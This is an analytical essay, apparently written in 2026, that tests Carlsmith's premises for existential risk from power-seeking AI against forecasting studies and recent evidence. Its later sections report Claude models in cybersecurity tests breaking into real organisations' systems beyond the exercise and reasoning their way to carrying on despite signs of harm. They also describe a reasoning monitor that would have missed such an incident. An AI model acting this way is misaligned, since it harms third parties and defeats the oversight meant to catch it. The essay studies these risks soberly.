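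Some of the answers depended heavily on wording. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance of APS systems by 2070 but only a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by the same date. Carlsmith noted that both estimates can be right, since the definitions differ, but left open whether the differences justify so large a gap. One superforecaster gave separate forecasts for two readings of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged them. The group also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control general AI by 2200 if such AI arrives by 2070. This question differs from Carlsmith's and allows another 130 years for a catastrophe to occur.

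Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little, for three reasons. The superforecasters' written arguments had not changed his view much. He was unsure how far to defer to their numbers alone on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. And he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he does. This third reason could be used to dismiss any disagreement, since anyone can say afterwards that they expected it. Carlsmith admits that he did not explicitly forecast the result, though he thinks he would have expected lower numbers than his own.

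He did accept a rule that limits this kind of dismissal. If higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried or more confident in his view, then lower numbers had to make him at least somewhat less so. He also conceded that good forecasters may be best at judging how much weight each consideration deserves, a skill their written arguments would not show. Someone protecting the conclusion as a matter of policy would not have granted either point. The study settled none of his bets, because even a skilled forecaster's prediction is only an opinion about the outcome.

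### Looking for bets that settle sooner

Most of the bets will stay open for decades, and researchers have tried to find questions that would resolve the disagreement earlier. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters exchanged arguments about threats to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. One participant later complained that their group had barely argued.

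The institute followed this in April and May 2023 with a smaller, more intensive project, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI, all experts in the field, and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks the participants read, forecast and debated online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

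At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Even that movement owed little to the debate: of six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the attention that politicians and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding does not seem to be the explanation either, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. (The project counted only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years as existential catastrophe, so a future in which people live comfortably under the permanent control of machines, which might be a catastrophe for Carlsmith, would not have qualified.)

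The participants then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds the most. For each question, they estimated the chance of a yes and how likely they would consider catastrophe after a yes and after a no. As an example of a fairly informative question, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and the chance of a yes at 20%. A yes would raise this person's risk estimate to 3.37%, and a no would lower it to 0.41%. Weighted by the chance of each answer, the two estimates must still average 1%.

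One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a system able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who put little trust in theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations. The concerned group would be reassured if no such system was found, because years of progress would have passed without the predicted abilities appearing. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, a reduction of about 5%.

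So about 95% of that gap would be expected to remain after one of the best near-term tests that 22 people could devise. Part of the reason is that the two groups were uncertain about different things, so evidence that resolved one group's doubts would often not change the other's views. The concerned participants would learn most from evidence about progress in alignment research, and the sceptics from evidence about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking. Near-term economic effects and many common measures of AI's abilities were weak cruxes for both groups.

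The result is consistent with both groups being willing to learn. Both named outcomes that would change their minds, and both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. They disagreed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with medians of 2045 and 2450. People who expect the decisive events after 2030 can't expect to learn much about them by 2030. Better questions may also exist. In a separate study with eight forecasters, questions developed through structured interviews with experts were on average nine times as informative as comparison questions from two forecasting platforms.

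Other findings are harder to reconcile with a set of independent bets. For each group, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably meant to treat such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence, and not simply to follow the crowd. They also trace much of the disagreement to starting assumptions that aren't specific to AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after more intelligent ones arrived. An answer about METR's tests might not change either assumption.

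### Checking the forecasters' records

If the disagreement won't resolve soon, the forecasters' records on other questions might show whom to trust. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions that have been resolved. It evaluates the tournament's 169 participants, not specifically the 22 people in the later project.

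Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. On four benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

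The experts gave these four results higher probabilities by factors of 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. Treating the results as separate bets and multiplying the factors gives about 65, which overstates the evidence because the results aren't independent. Faster progress in language models would raise all four scores together. The evidence also bears on how quickly AI improves, while the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises disagreed with him mainly about what happens after dangerous systems exist.

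Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate across all the resolved questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons. Individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so for now short-term accuracy is little help in choosing between 0.12% and 20%.

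### Carlsmith on whether the worry can be tested

In June 2023, on the Future of Life Institute's *Joe Carlsmith on How We Change Our Minds About AI Risk*, the host asked whether the possibility of a disaster without a gradual build-up of accidents would make the idea of AI risk hard to debunk. Carlsmith agreed that it would, because nobody can update their beliefs along the way if the good and bad futures look the same until the last second. But he said he would be surprised by a world like that, because some evidence ought to appear earlier. In the bad futures he considered more typical, people would see plenty of signs that they did not understand their systems and would press ahead anyway.

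Carlsmith thought that scenarios in which things go well also imply predictions. These may include progress in alignment research, companies being reluctant to deploy systems they distrust, or governments slowing AI development. Anyone whose hope depends on one of these should become more worried if it keeps failing to happen, and less worried if it does happen. He allowed that enough progress in understanding and controlling AI could leave a person reassured on balance.

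He was less willing to take comfort from the harmlessness of existing systems. He said the claim had always been that systems beyond some threshold of ability might destroy the world, not that existing ones would. This follows from how he had set up the bets two years earlier, though it could sound like an excuse. The premise about high-impact failures concerns APS systems, so the harmlessness of a weaker system does not test it.

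Yet in the same conversation Carlsmith counted the behaviour of a weaker system as a mildly worrying sign. Early in 2023 Microsoft had released a chatbot that threatened some of its users. He did not think the chatbot was pursuing a goal, but he took the episode as evidence that training can produce capable systems that their makers don't understand. If alarming behaviour is evidence of that, ordinary behaviour from chatbots must be at least slight evidence against it, by the rule he applied to the superforecasters. He said only that the lack of danger so far was not much of a signal, which leaves room for a small update. Counting only the alarming cases would repeat the mistake he had criticised in the worried person he overheard in 2018.

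He also thought there might be little time between a serious failure and a final one. An AI that killed a million people and then lost would have to be powerful enough to kill them but wrong about its chances of winning. If the time between failures is that short, the bets on high-impact failures and disempowerment might be settled at almost the same time, and the first would give little useful warning about the second.

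### Are the numbers reliable enough to score?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that probabilities of existential risk from AI are meaningful enough to guide governments. They don't object to such forecasting as an academic activity, but they think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a forecaster could provide that justification in only three ways.

One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases, as insurers do with the accident records of similar drivers, but no past event resembles losing control of a superintelligent machine closely enough to count. Another is to calculate from a theory. Scientists can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid strike because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, but nobody has a comparable theory of technology and politics. Forecasters therefore have to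 rely on their own judgement, and in the 2022 tournament, estimates of AI extinction risk near the top of the experts' range were at least a hundred times those near the bottom of the superforecasters' range.

Records reveal very little about how well a forecaster judges rare events, though a good record might otherwise justify trusting their judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who always know the true probability of an event. F reports it, and so does G, except that G never reports less than 1%. G could exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. But their forecasts differ on only about one event in a hundred, and then by a tiny amount, so showing that F is better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts using the logarithmic score, and about a trillion using the Brier score.

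Those figures are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, so most of the variation in their scores comes from luck in which events each one faced. If both forecast the same events, that luck largely cancels, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough on the logarithmic score. If every event had a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor do not make this calculation, and it only partly weakens their point, since nobody has a thousand resolved forecasts about threats like this one.

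They also suspect that the estimates persist because there is so little evidence to change anyone's mind, so forecasts mostly reflect what people believed when they joined the debate. If that is right, a credence could last for decades without anyone protecting it, because nothing tests it.

A Metaculus staff member replied that people who refuse to give numbers are still forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Both statements depend on estimates, and readers can't tell how large they are. Numbers also let people follow changes in opinion. In the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, some commentators were still writing that it would not, while the Metaculus forecast rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February.

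The reply also describes a hypothetical sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand after an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand contributes one in a hundred thousand to the present estimate, which is ten times the sceptic's figure. The example was meant to show how numbers clarify a disagreement, and its mistake supports that point, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had said only that the risk was remote.

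The forecast about Ukraine supports the argument less well, because that question had a clear answer within about ten weeks and most of Carlsmith's questions do not. The reply shows that numbers make beliefs easier to compare and criticise, which was Carlsmith's reason for using them, but it doesn't show that the numbers are accurate enough to justify a costly law.

Splitting the risk into premises eases the difficulty with rare events, because most of the credences in the reviewers' table are far enough from zero for a single outcome to matter. If alignment proves easy, that outcome will favour Carlsmith's 40% credence that it is hard over Kokotajlo's 75% by 2.4 to 1. It would favour a credence of 0.1% over one of 1% by only 1.009 to 1, so it could hardly separate two sceptics. But each premise still concerns something that will happen at most once, and dividing an unprecedented event into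 six parts does not supply past cases for any of them.

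## Which premises have been tested so far

Carlsmith's deadline is still 44 years away, but there is already a good deal of evidence bearing on his premises, much more than there was in 2023. That year, Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* reported strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals. For example, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to go round in circles, crashing and catching fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race. But Hadshar knew of no public example of an AI system seeking power in ways its makers had not intended, and judged the evidence for existential risk from such power-seeking "concerning but inconclusive".

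Hadshar also interviewed six researchers who work on existential risk from AI, none of them sceptics. Several said their concern rested only in small part on the behaviour of existing systems and more on conceptual arguments. One thought the systems of the time might not be goal-directed enough to seek power. This is a reasonable position, but it means harmless behaviour in 2023 could not have reassured these researchers much. The systems of 2026 are a fairer test because they are far more capable.

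### Timelines

The premise about timelines requires only one system that has advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, and that somebody can afford to build.

To have advanced capability, a system must outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring power. Carlsmith adds that it should more or less fully automate those tasks, which is a harder standard to meet. AI systems have proved theorems that human mathematicians had failed to prove, but that is different from running a research project from start to finish. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR estimated that the task length at which the model would succeed half the time was at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. In June, METR (2026) gave a later model,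 Claude Mythos 5, 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. Agents can also recreate some complex programs without access to the source code, which METR (2026) estimates would take humans weeks.

METR concluded in June that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. By November this was less clear. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders cannot easily check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic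 in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Hacking is another of Carlsmith's examples. In August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of the development of a model called Astra because, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), it had crossed a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. That danger makes the "advanced" label hard to dismiss, though it doesn't show that Astra outperforms the best human hackers.

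Agentic planning is easier to establish, because Carlsmith set a low standard for it. He counted MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to choose its moves. In 2021 he was unsure about language models, since their output need not reveal whether they had planned. But any internal process qualified if it was close enough to planning to justify the same predictions. In tests that Anthropic examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), models pursued one objective for roughly 10 to 34 hours. An observer could have predicted much of what they did by asking what would help them achieve it.

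Strategic awareness is the vaguest of the three properties, and Carlsmith writes that it "comes in degrees". As a rough guide, he suggests that a system with strategic awareness could say about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. It would also have to use this understanding in its plans. Today's chatbots can discuss both questions fluently. The planning condition is harder to check, but Anthropic's tests provide some evidence. One model needed an online account, worked out that it would have to pay for something first, and looked for money. When that failed, it found a free alternative. This looks like planning by a system that understands what resources are good for.

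A doubter could use the same test to argue the opposite, because the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation while it was acting on the real internet, and Carlsmith's definition requires a reasonably accurate picture of the real world. Anthropic's analysis weakens this objection. When its researchers showed the same evidence to fresh copies of the model, without the preceding history, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The model apparently had the ability to recognise a real system but did not use it well, and Carlsmith's definition does not specify whether having the ability is enough.

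A forecaster can use this kind of vagueness to postpone a verdict. Whenever a system meets one definition of "strategic awareness", the forecaster can adopt a slightly stricter one without contradicting anything Carlsmith wrote. Averaging over definitions can have a similar effect, even when nobody intends it. Suppose the superforecaster whose two answers Carlsmith averaged had said 90% on a loose definition and 40% on a strict one, for an average of 65%. If somebody then builds a system that meets only the loose definition, the 90% becomes 100%, but the 40% can stay the same because the strict prediction is still unresolved, so the average rises only to 70%.

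The premise about timelines, as worded in 2021, has probably come true. Companies already sell access to models of this kind, so cost is no obstacle. Someone can still disagree by reading "fully automate" strictly, or by adopting the more exact threshold that Carlsmith himself preferred, that machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. If the premise is true, the outcome favours Carlsmith's 65% over David Wallace's 10% by 6.5 to 1.

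Carlsmith's definition of APS systems deliberately includes weaker systems that might not be very threatening, and he warned readers to bear this in mind when assigning probabilities. Anyone who reads the definition loosely enough to count the models of 2026 has to use the same reading for the later premises, and weak APS systems are less likely to do a trillion dollars of damage or take control from humanity.

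### Incentives

In 2021 Carlsmith thought that existing AI systems lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. This was partly because nobody knew how to build systems with both, but he allowed that it might also be evidence about which systems would matter economically. The evidence now suggests that agentic systems will matter, because companies are competing to sell agents that can carry out long tasks with little supervision.

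*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints about Anthropic by a critic, Nathan Calvin, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and the fact that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed with the thrust of the criticism but, in Mowshowitz's summary, treated these items as ordinary business. If they are, ordinary business now includes spending heavily on systems that can plan and carry out research.

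Carlsmith uses "incentives" broadly, as in his example of flammable tables, so the premise can hold even if companies only want the work done and don't care whether the system doing it has strategic awareness. His own doubt was that companies might combine specialised systems, with one to propose plans, another to predict profits and a third to check that the plans were legal. But he pointed out that such a combination could itself be a strategically aware planner. Specialised systems would therefore make the premise false only if companies could use them to do the valuable work without the systems forming an APS system in combination.

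Companies also have reasons to hold back. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) for the following week reports that OpenAI said it would slow its development of AI models after an agent being tested hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. But a company can have both strong incentives to build something and strong reasons for caution, and OpenAI did not give up such systems.

For anyone who accepts that APS systems exist, the premise about incentives is nearly settled. Someone who thinks they do not exist yet can say that this premise has not been tested, because the incentives we see are for building something weaker. If both premises are granted, Carlsmith's 2021 estimate becomes 9.9%, so most of the disagreement is about the later premises.

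### Alignment difficulty

The premise about alignment difficulty is that practically PS-aligned APS systems would be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. A system that misbehaves is evidence for this premise but doesn't prove it, because its developers might have been able to avoid the problem with little extra effort.

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's September assessment, which covers four incidents in cybersecurity tests built by one outside partner. In the tests, Claude models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected, and they gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards against hacking that its released models have, as is usual in such tests.

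Whether this was misalignment depends on why the models did it. When Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* in July 2026, it considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. If so, the models resemble Carlsmith's trading program that misjudged a stock.

Anthropic withdrew this explanation in September, after rerunning Mythos 5 from various points in its incident with edited evidence. When the researchers made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour did not change much. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that the models had shown two kinds of misalignment: they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they kept trying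 to solve the task even when this could cause harm. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise and attacked it.

Carlsmith's list of possible power-seeking behaviours includes breaking out of a contained environment, hacking and getting access to money. The incidents involved behaviour of this sort that the designers had not intended. However, the models had been told to hack something, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to conceal their actions. These facts place an important limit on what the incidents show. Carlsmith's definition still covers a system that seeks power only as a means to an assigned task, as long as the behaviour is unintended and comes from a problem with the system's objectives. Hadshar could say in 2023 that there were no public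 examples, but saying so now requires a narrower reading of "power-seeking" or an argument that the fault lay somewhere other than the models' objectives.

The number of incidents does not show how often models behave like this. After finding the fourth, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. But its first scan flagged only 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, so dividing four by 481 million would be misleading. A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gives a more useful rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the institute gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

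In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Biased reasoning had also generally declined across Anthropic's released models, and more alignment training reduced it further. If developers can make this much progress in a few months, practical PS-alignment may not be so much harder after all.

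That conclusion is also open to doubt. Anthropic could not find a single root cause. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so the test may be weak evidence of what they would do in the real world. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the system to conclude that nothing was real.

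Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to conduct a cyberattack. This matters for Carlsmith's premise, because practical PS-alignment depends on the inputs a system would actually receive. A model that is misaligned in these tests could still be practically PS-aligned when used to write spreadsheets. But customers will use such models for more than spreadsheets, and this distinction becomes less reassuring as the work becomes more varied.

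Outside reviewers have mostly agreed that the current danger is low, though their reasons bear on the premise in different ways. Early in 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) put the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 at very low but not negligible, relying partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. In August, Anthropic discovered that an early version of that model had broken into third-party systems during a test in January. This does not contradict METR's argument, because the break-in happened in a test and not in public use, but it shows that a lack of known incidents depends partly on how hard people have looked.

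Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment running through all their behaviour. It also acknowledged that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they did not think Anthropic's evidence could confidently rule out misalignment. They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto their review, although it redacted nothing.

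Their judgement offers little support to either side on alignment difficulty. If the models are safe because they are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, their safety is no evidence that more capable models would be easy to align. The judgement is also a reason to hesitate before calling them APS systems. Anyone who decides they are not should give less weight to both their misbehaviour and their harmlessness, because the premise does not cover such systems.

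### When a company catches the fault in time

In August 2026 OpenAI delayed the release of a model, citing a safety review, according to X-Risk Daily. If a review like this finds a serious fault in a model's alignment, that could be evidence for or against the premise, which concerns systems that are "superficially attractive to deploy". A model is no longer attractive to deploy if it fails testing so clearly that its maker won't release it. Testing can then remove some of the dangerous systems Carlsmith was worried about, which makes the premise less likely. But a company that wants a product has every reason to align it, so its failure to build a model it can release is evidence that aligned systems are hard to build.

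Which effect is larger depends on how many flawed models pass testing. Suppose a company builds ten models, six of them flawed, and its tests catch five of the six. It releases the other five, one of which is flawed. An outsider who hears about the cancelled releases learns that flaws are common and that the tests often work, but not that a flawed model is already on sale. Mythos 5 seems to be such a model. Anthropic released it and admits that its pre-release checks had not warned of misalignment this severe.

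"Much harder" also looks like an exaggeration if the company can actually fix the problem in a held-back model within a few weeks. But the short delay is not reassuring if the revised model is only better at passing the tests.

The premise remains unsettled. The incidents make Thorstad's 0.1% look too low on Carlsmith's wording, since a leading developer released a system with a serious fault that its tests had missed. They give much less reason to choose between Carlsmith's 40% and Kokotajlo's 75%, because someone who held either estimate could have expected some misbehaviour, some improvement after it came to light, and continuing doubt about whether the improvement was real.

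### High-impact failures

The premise about high-impact failures has the clearest threshold of the six, more than about $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars. Nothing close to this has happened. There seems to be no published total for the damage from the 2026 incidents, but even at $10 million each, it would take 100,000 of them to reach the threshold.

Some of the harm AI has done would not count, however large it was. Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune* in November that Anthropic had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI. People were using the AI to attack others, so this was misuse rather than a system seeking power against its designers' intentions. Incidents in tests are more debatable, because it is unclear whether a model under evaluation has been "deployed", but the damage so far is too small for the answer to matter.

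The absence of a trillion-dollar failure so far is very weak evidence. Suppose that APS systems first appeared in 2026, that alignment is difficult, and that Carlsmith's 65% chance of high-impact failures is spread evenly over the 44 years from 2027 to 2070. The chance of no such failure in all 44 years is 35%, so the chance of none in any single year is 0.35<sup>1/44</sup>, or about 97.6%. By the earlier formula for dividing the blame, one year without a failure would lower the 40% credence in difficult alignment to 39.4%. It would also lower the 65% chance of failure to about 64%, because there would be one less year for a failure to happen.

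These figures are original to this text, and an even spread probably puts too much of the risk in the first few years. If failures become more likely as systems become more powerful, quiet early years are even weaker evidence. They would be stronger evidence for someone who expected a disaster soon after the first APS systems appeared. Someone who thought difficult alignment would bring a 50% chance of a high-impact failure each year would have to lower their credence in difficult alignment from 40% to 25% after one quiet year.

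The smaller incidents are more informative, because they resemble the warning shots that Carlsmith thought would prompt a response, and companies and testers have responded. OpenAI slowed down, and the British institute no longer switches on internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the company's own changes, including closer monitoring and stricter conditions for outside partners who test models without the usual safeguards. People who think the world will cope, such as the superforecasters with their median of 25%, would have predicted these responses. It is less clear whether companies will respond as well when the fault is subtler and the next release is worth more.

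### Disempowerment

The disempowerment premise has not been tested yet, because Carlsmith's 40% estimate is conditional on high-impact failures having occurred, and they have not. The fact that people still control the world's institutions is therefore not evidence for or against the estimate.

Only indirect evidence is available. Unintended power-seeking would probably have to survive attempts to stop it to grow from an incident into permanent control, and the incidents in Anthropic's tests showed few signs of that. The models worked alone and did not hide their tracks. One stopped its attack as soon as it realised that its surroundings were real, but it carried on in most of the reruns.

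Anthropic's safety case also gives some idea of how much protection there would be if alignment failed. Its *Risk Report* calls undetected severe misalignment throughout a model "very unlikely", but says only that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Anthropic is therefore more confident that its models are not misaligned in this way than that it could prevent the consequences if they were. These judgments apply to the models of mid-2026, which METR thought too limited to pose much danger. Disagreement about disempowerment is mostly about whether defences will keep up with much more capable systems, which no one can observe yet.

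Evidence on this may come from inside AI companies before it reaches the public. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed misalignment risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If companies repeatedly lost control of their agents and struggled to regain it, a forecaster should raise the 40%, even though the premise would still be untested.

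### Has anyone redefined a premise to save it?

So far, the premises about timelines and incentives have been the most testable. Progress could have stalled, or companies could have found that narrow systems that don't plan did everything they wanted, and either would have counted against Carlsmith's argument. There is evidence for and against the premise about alignment difficulty, but no agreed way to measure whether aligned systems are "much harder" to build. The premise about high-impact failures has a clear measure but no result yet.

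There is no sign that Carlsmith or anyone else has changed a premise to protect it from this evidence. The closest case is Anthropic's reinterpretation of its incidents. According to Calvin's list, the company had also told Congress in a letter that the incidents resulted from a misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals, but it later walked the letter back. Anthropic revised its account of what had happened without changing what it meant by "misaligned", and the new account was less flattering to the company. Anthropic did update its threshold for the automation of AI research between its two risk reports of 2026. This shows that those who set a test can also revise it, but the threshold is part of the company's safety policy and plays no role in Carlsmith's argument.

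This is weaker evidence against a hard core than it may seem. The results so far have mostly favoured the premises, so their supporters have had little need to rescue them. Sceptics have had more reason to adopt a stricter definition of an APS system. That would reverse if the 2030s passed with capable AI agents in wide use and no serious failures. Someone who had counted the models of 2026 as APS systems might then say that they had never qualified, and that the forecast of high-impact failures was only starting to be tested. Forecasters could guard against this by writing down now whether they think today's models qualify.

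## Whether the list of premises is itself protected

If the argument has a hard core, it could be Carlsmith's list of premises. A forecaster who writes down whether today's models count as APS systems has fixed the meaning of one premise but still accepted the list. Everyone who replaces Carlsmith's credences with their own has accepted it too. They agree to ask these six questions, in this order, and to treat a yes to all six as the way to catastrophe. Revising credences never adds a premise or merges two, so it leaves the list unchanged.

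The order of the premises doesn't affect the product, as long as each credence is conditional on the premises before it. The choice of premises matters more, because people estimate conditional credences imperfectly. For instance, Carlsmith could have skipped high-impact failures and asked only how likely disempowerment is if alignment is difficult, since disempowering all of humanity would surely do more than a trillion dollars of damage. His 65% for high-impact failures and 40% for disempowerment imply a 26% chance. A reader who had never seen the intermediate step might well have said 40%, which would raise the total from 5.1% to 7.9%.

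### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%. By the following March Trump had passed four of them, and prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 74%. With two stages left, Silver's figures would have made it 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague of Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the case in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016) to attack a style of forecasting in which someone lists the stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a small number. Yudkowsky made three charges against it.

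One problem is that forecasters fail to update on the earlier stages. Silver should have estimated the fifth stage as if he had already seen Trump win the first four, and a candidate who could do that was much stronger than the one Silver had in mind in 2015. Silver presumably knew this rule, but Yudkowsky argues that people change their beliefs less when they only imagine a surprise than when they live through it.

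He also thinks people avoid assigning high probabilities. The market's 74% implied something like 90% for collecting enough delegates and 80% for then winning the convention, and a forecaster who gave those figures without a market to support them would have sounded overconfident. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue between two invented characters, has a more extreme example. Suppose a claim deserves a probability of 0.9 and somebody splits it into 24 parts. A reader who gives each part 0.95 ends up at 0.29, and would have to give each part 0.996 to reach 0.9.

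The remaining charge is that forecasters neglect other routes to the same outcome. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of the essay, points out that Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the convention, but Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that there was no fight.

The Trump case is weaker evidence than it looks. People betting in March 2016 knew how much Trump had won by, while Silver's 50% was conditional only on his getting through the first four stages. Carlsmith's essay on predictable updating gives a limit under which a credence of 25% has at most a 34% chance of ever reaching 74%. The market price therefore counts only mildly against Silver's 25%.

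Multiplying conditional probabilities is also not a fallacy in itself. One reader of the dialogue joked about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the formula is false, and said the real mistakes are treating optional stages as required and conditioning badly. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters broke questions down like this all the time. Another forecaster said it might help because people tend to overestimate the chance of something dramatic, such as a war after a border incident, and going through the steps brings the estimate down. But this forecaster's longest chain had only four steps.

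A list of premises can change under criticism. Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's breakdown of the chances that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) accepted that Yudkowsky had described "a way to screw up predictive modeling", but other readers could not find the alleged errors in Kaufman's estimate. One thought the bigger problem was that it put too much probability on "other" things going wrong. Kaufman had already built a second model that removed most of that, along with the steps that were almost sure to succeed.

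### How independent was Carlsmith's check?

Carlsmith discussed all three problems in his report and wrote the appendix mainly to address the list's length and the effects of wording.

The shorter version in the appendix drops incentives and combines the last three premises into one. If the result depended mainly on the number of premises, halving the list should have raised it, but the total stayed at about 5%. However, Carlsmith says he tried to keep his probabilities consistent across all the versions, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the number of premises doesn't matter.

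The shorter total is slightly too low. Whenever all six premises are true, so are the three, so the three together can't be less likely than the six. With the first two figures at 65% and 35%, the last should have been at least about 23%, not 20%. Rounding to the nearest five points could explain this, and Carlsmith says small differences are noise. But we would also expect this kind of error from someone fitting round numbers to a total already in mind.

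The positively worded version with six premises restates the original arithmetic, so it can't check it. Each figure is 100% minus the original credence, such as 35% that people won't be able to build APS systems and 20% that the incentives will be weak. Humanity avoids this catastrophe if any one of the six original premises fails, so the chance of avoiding it has to be 100% minus the original product. Carlsmith later explained that he meant the positive wording to address a different problem, which is that some readers consider scepticism a virtue and will put a low number on whatever claim is in front of them.

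### Soares and Lifland on what survival needs

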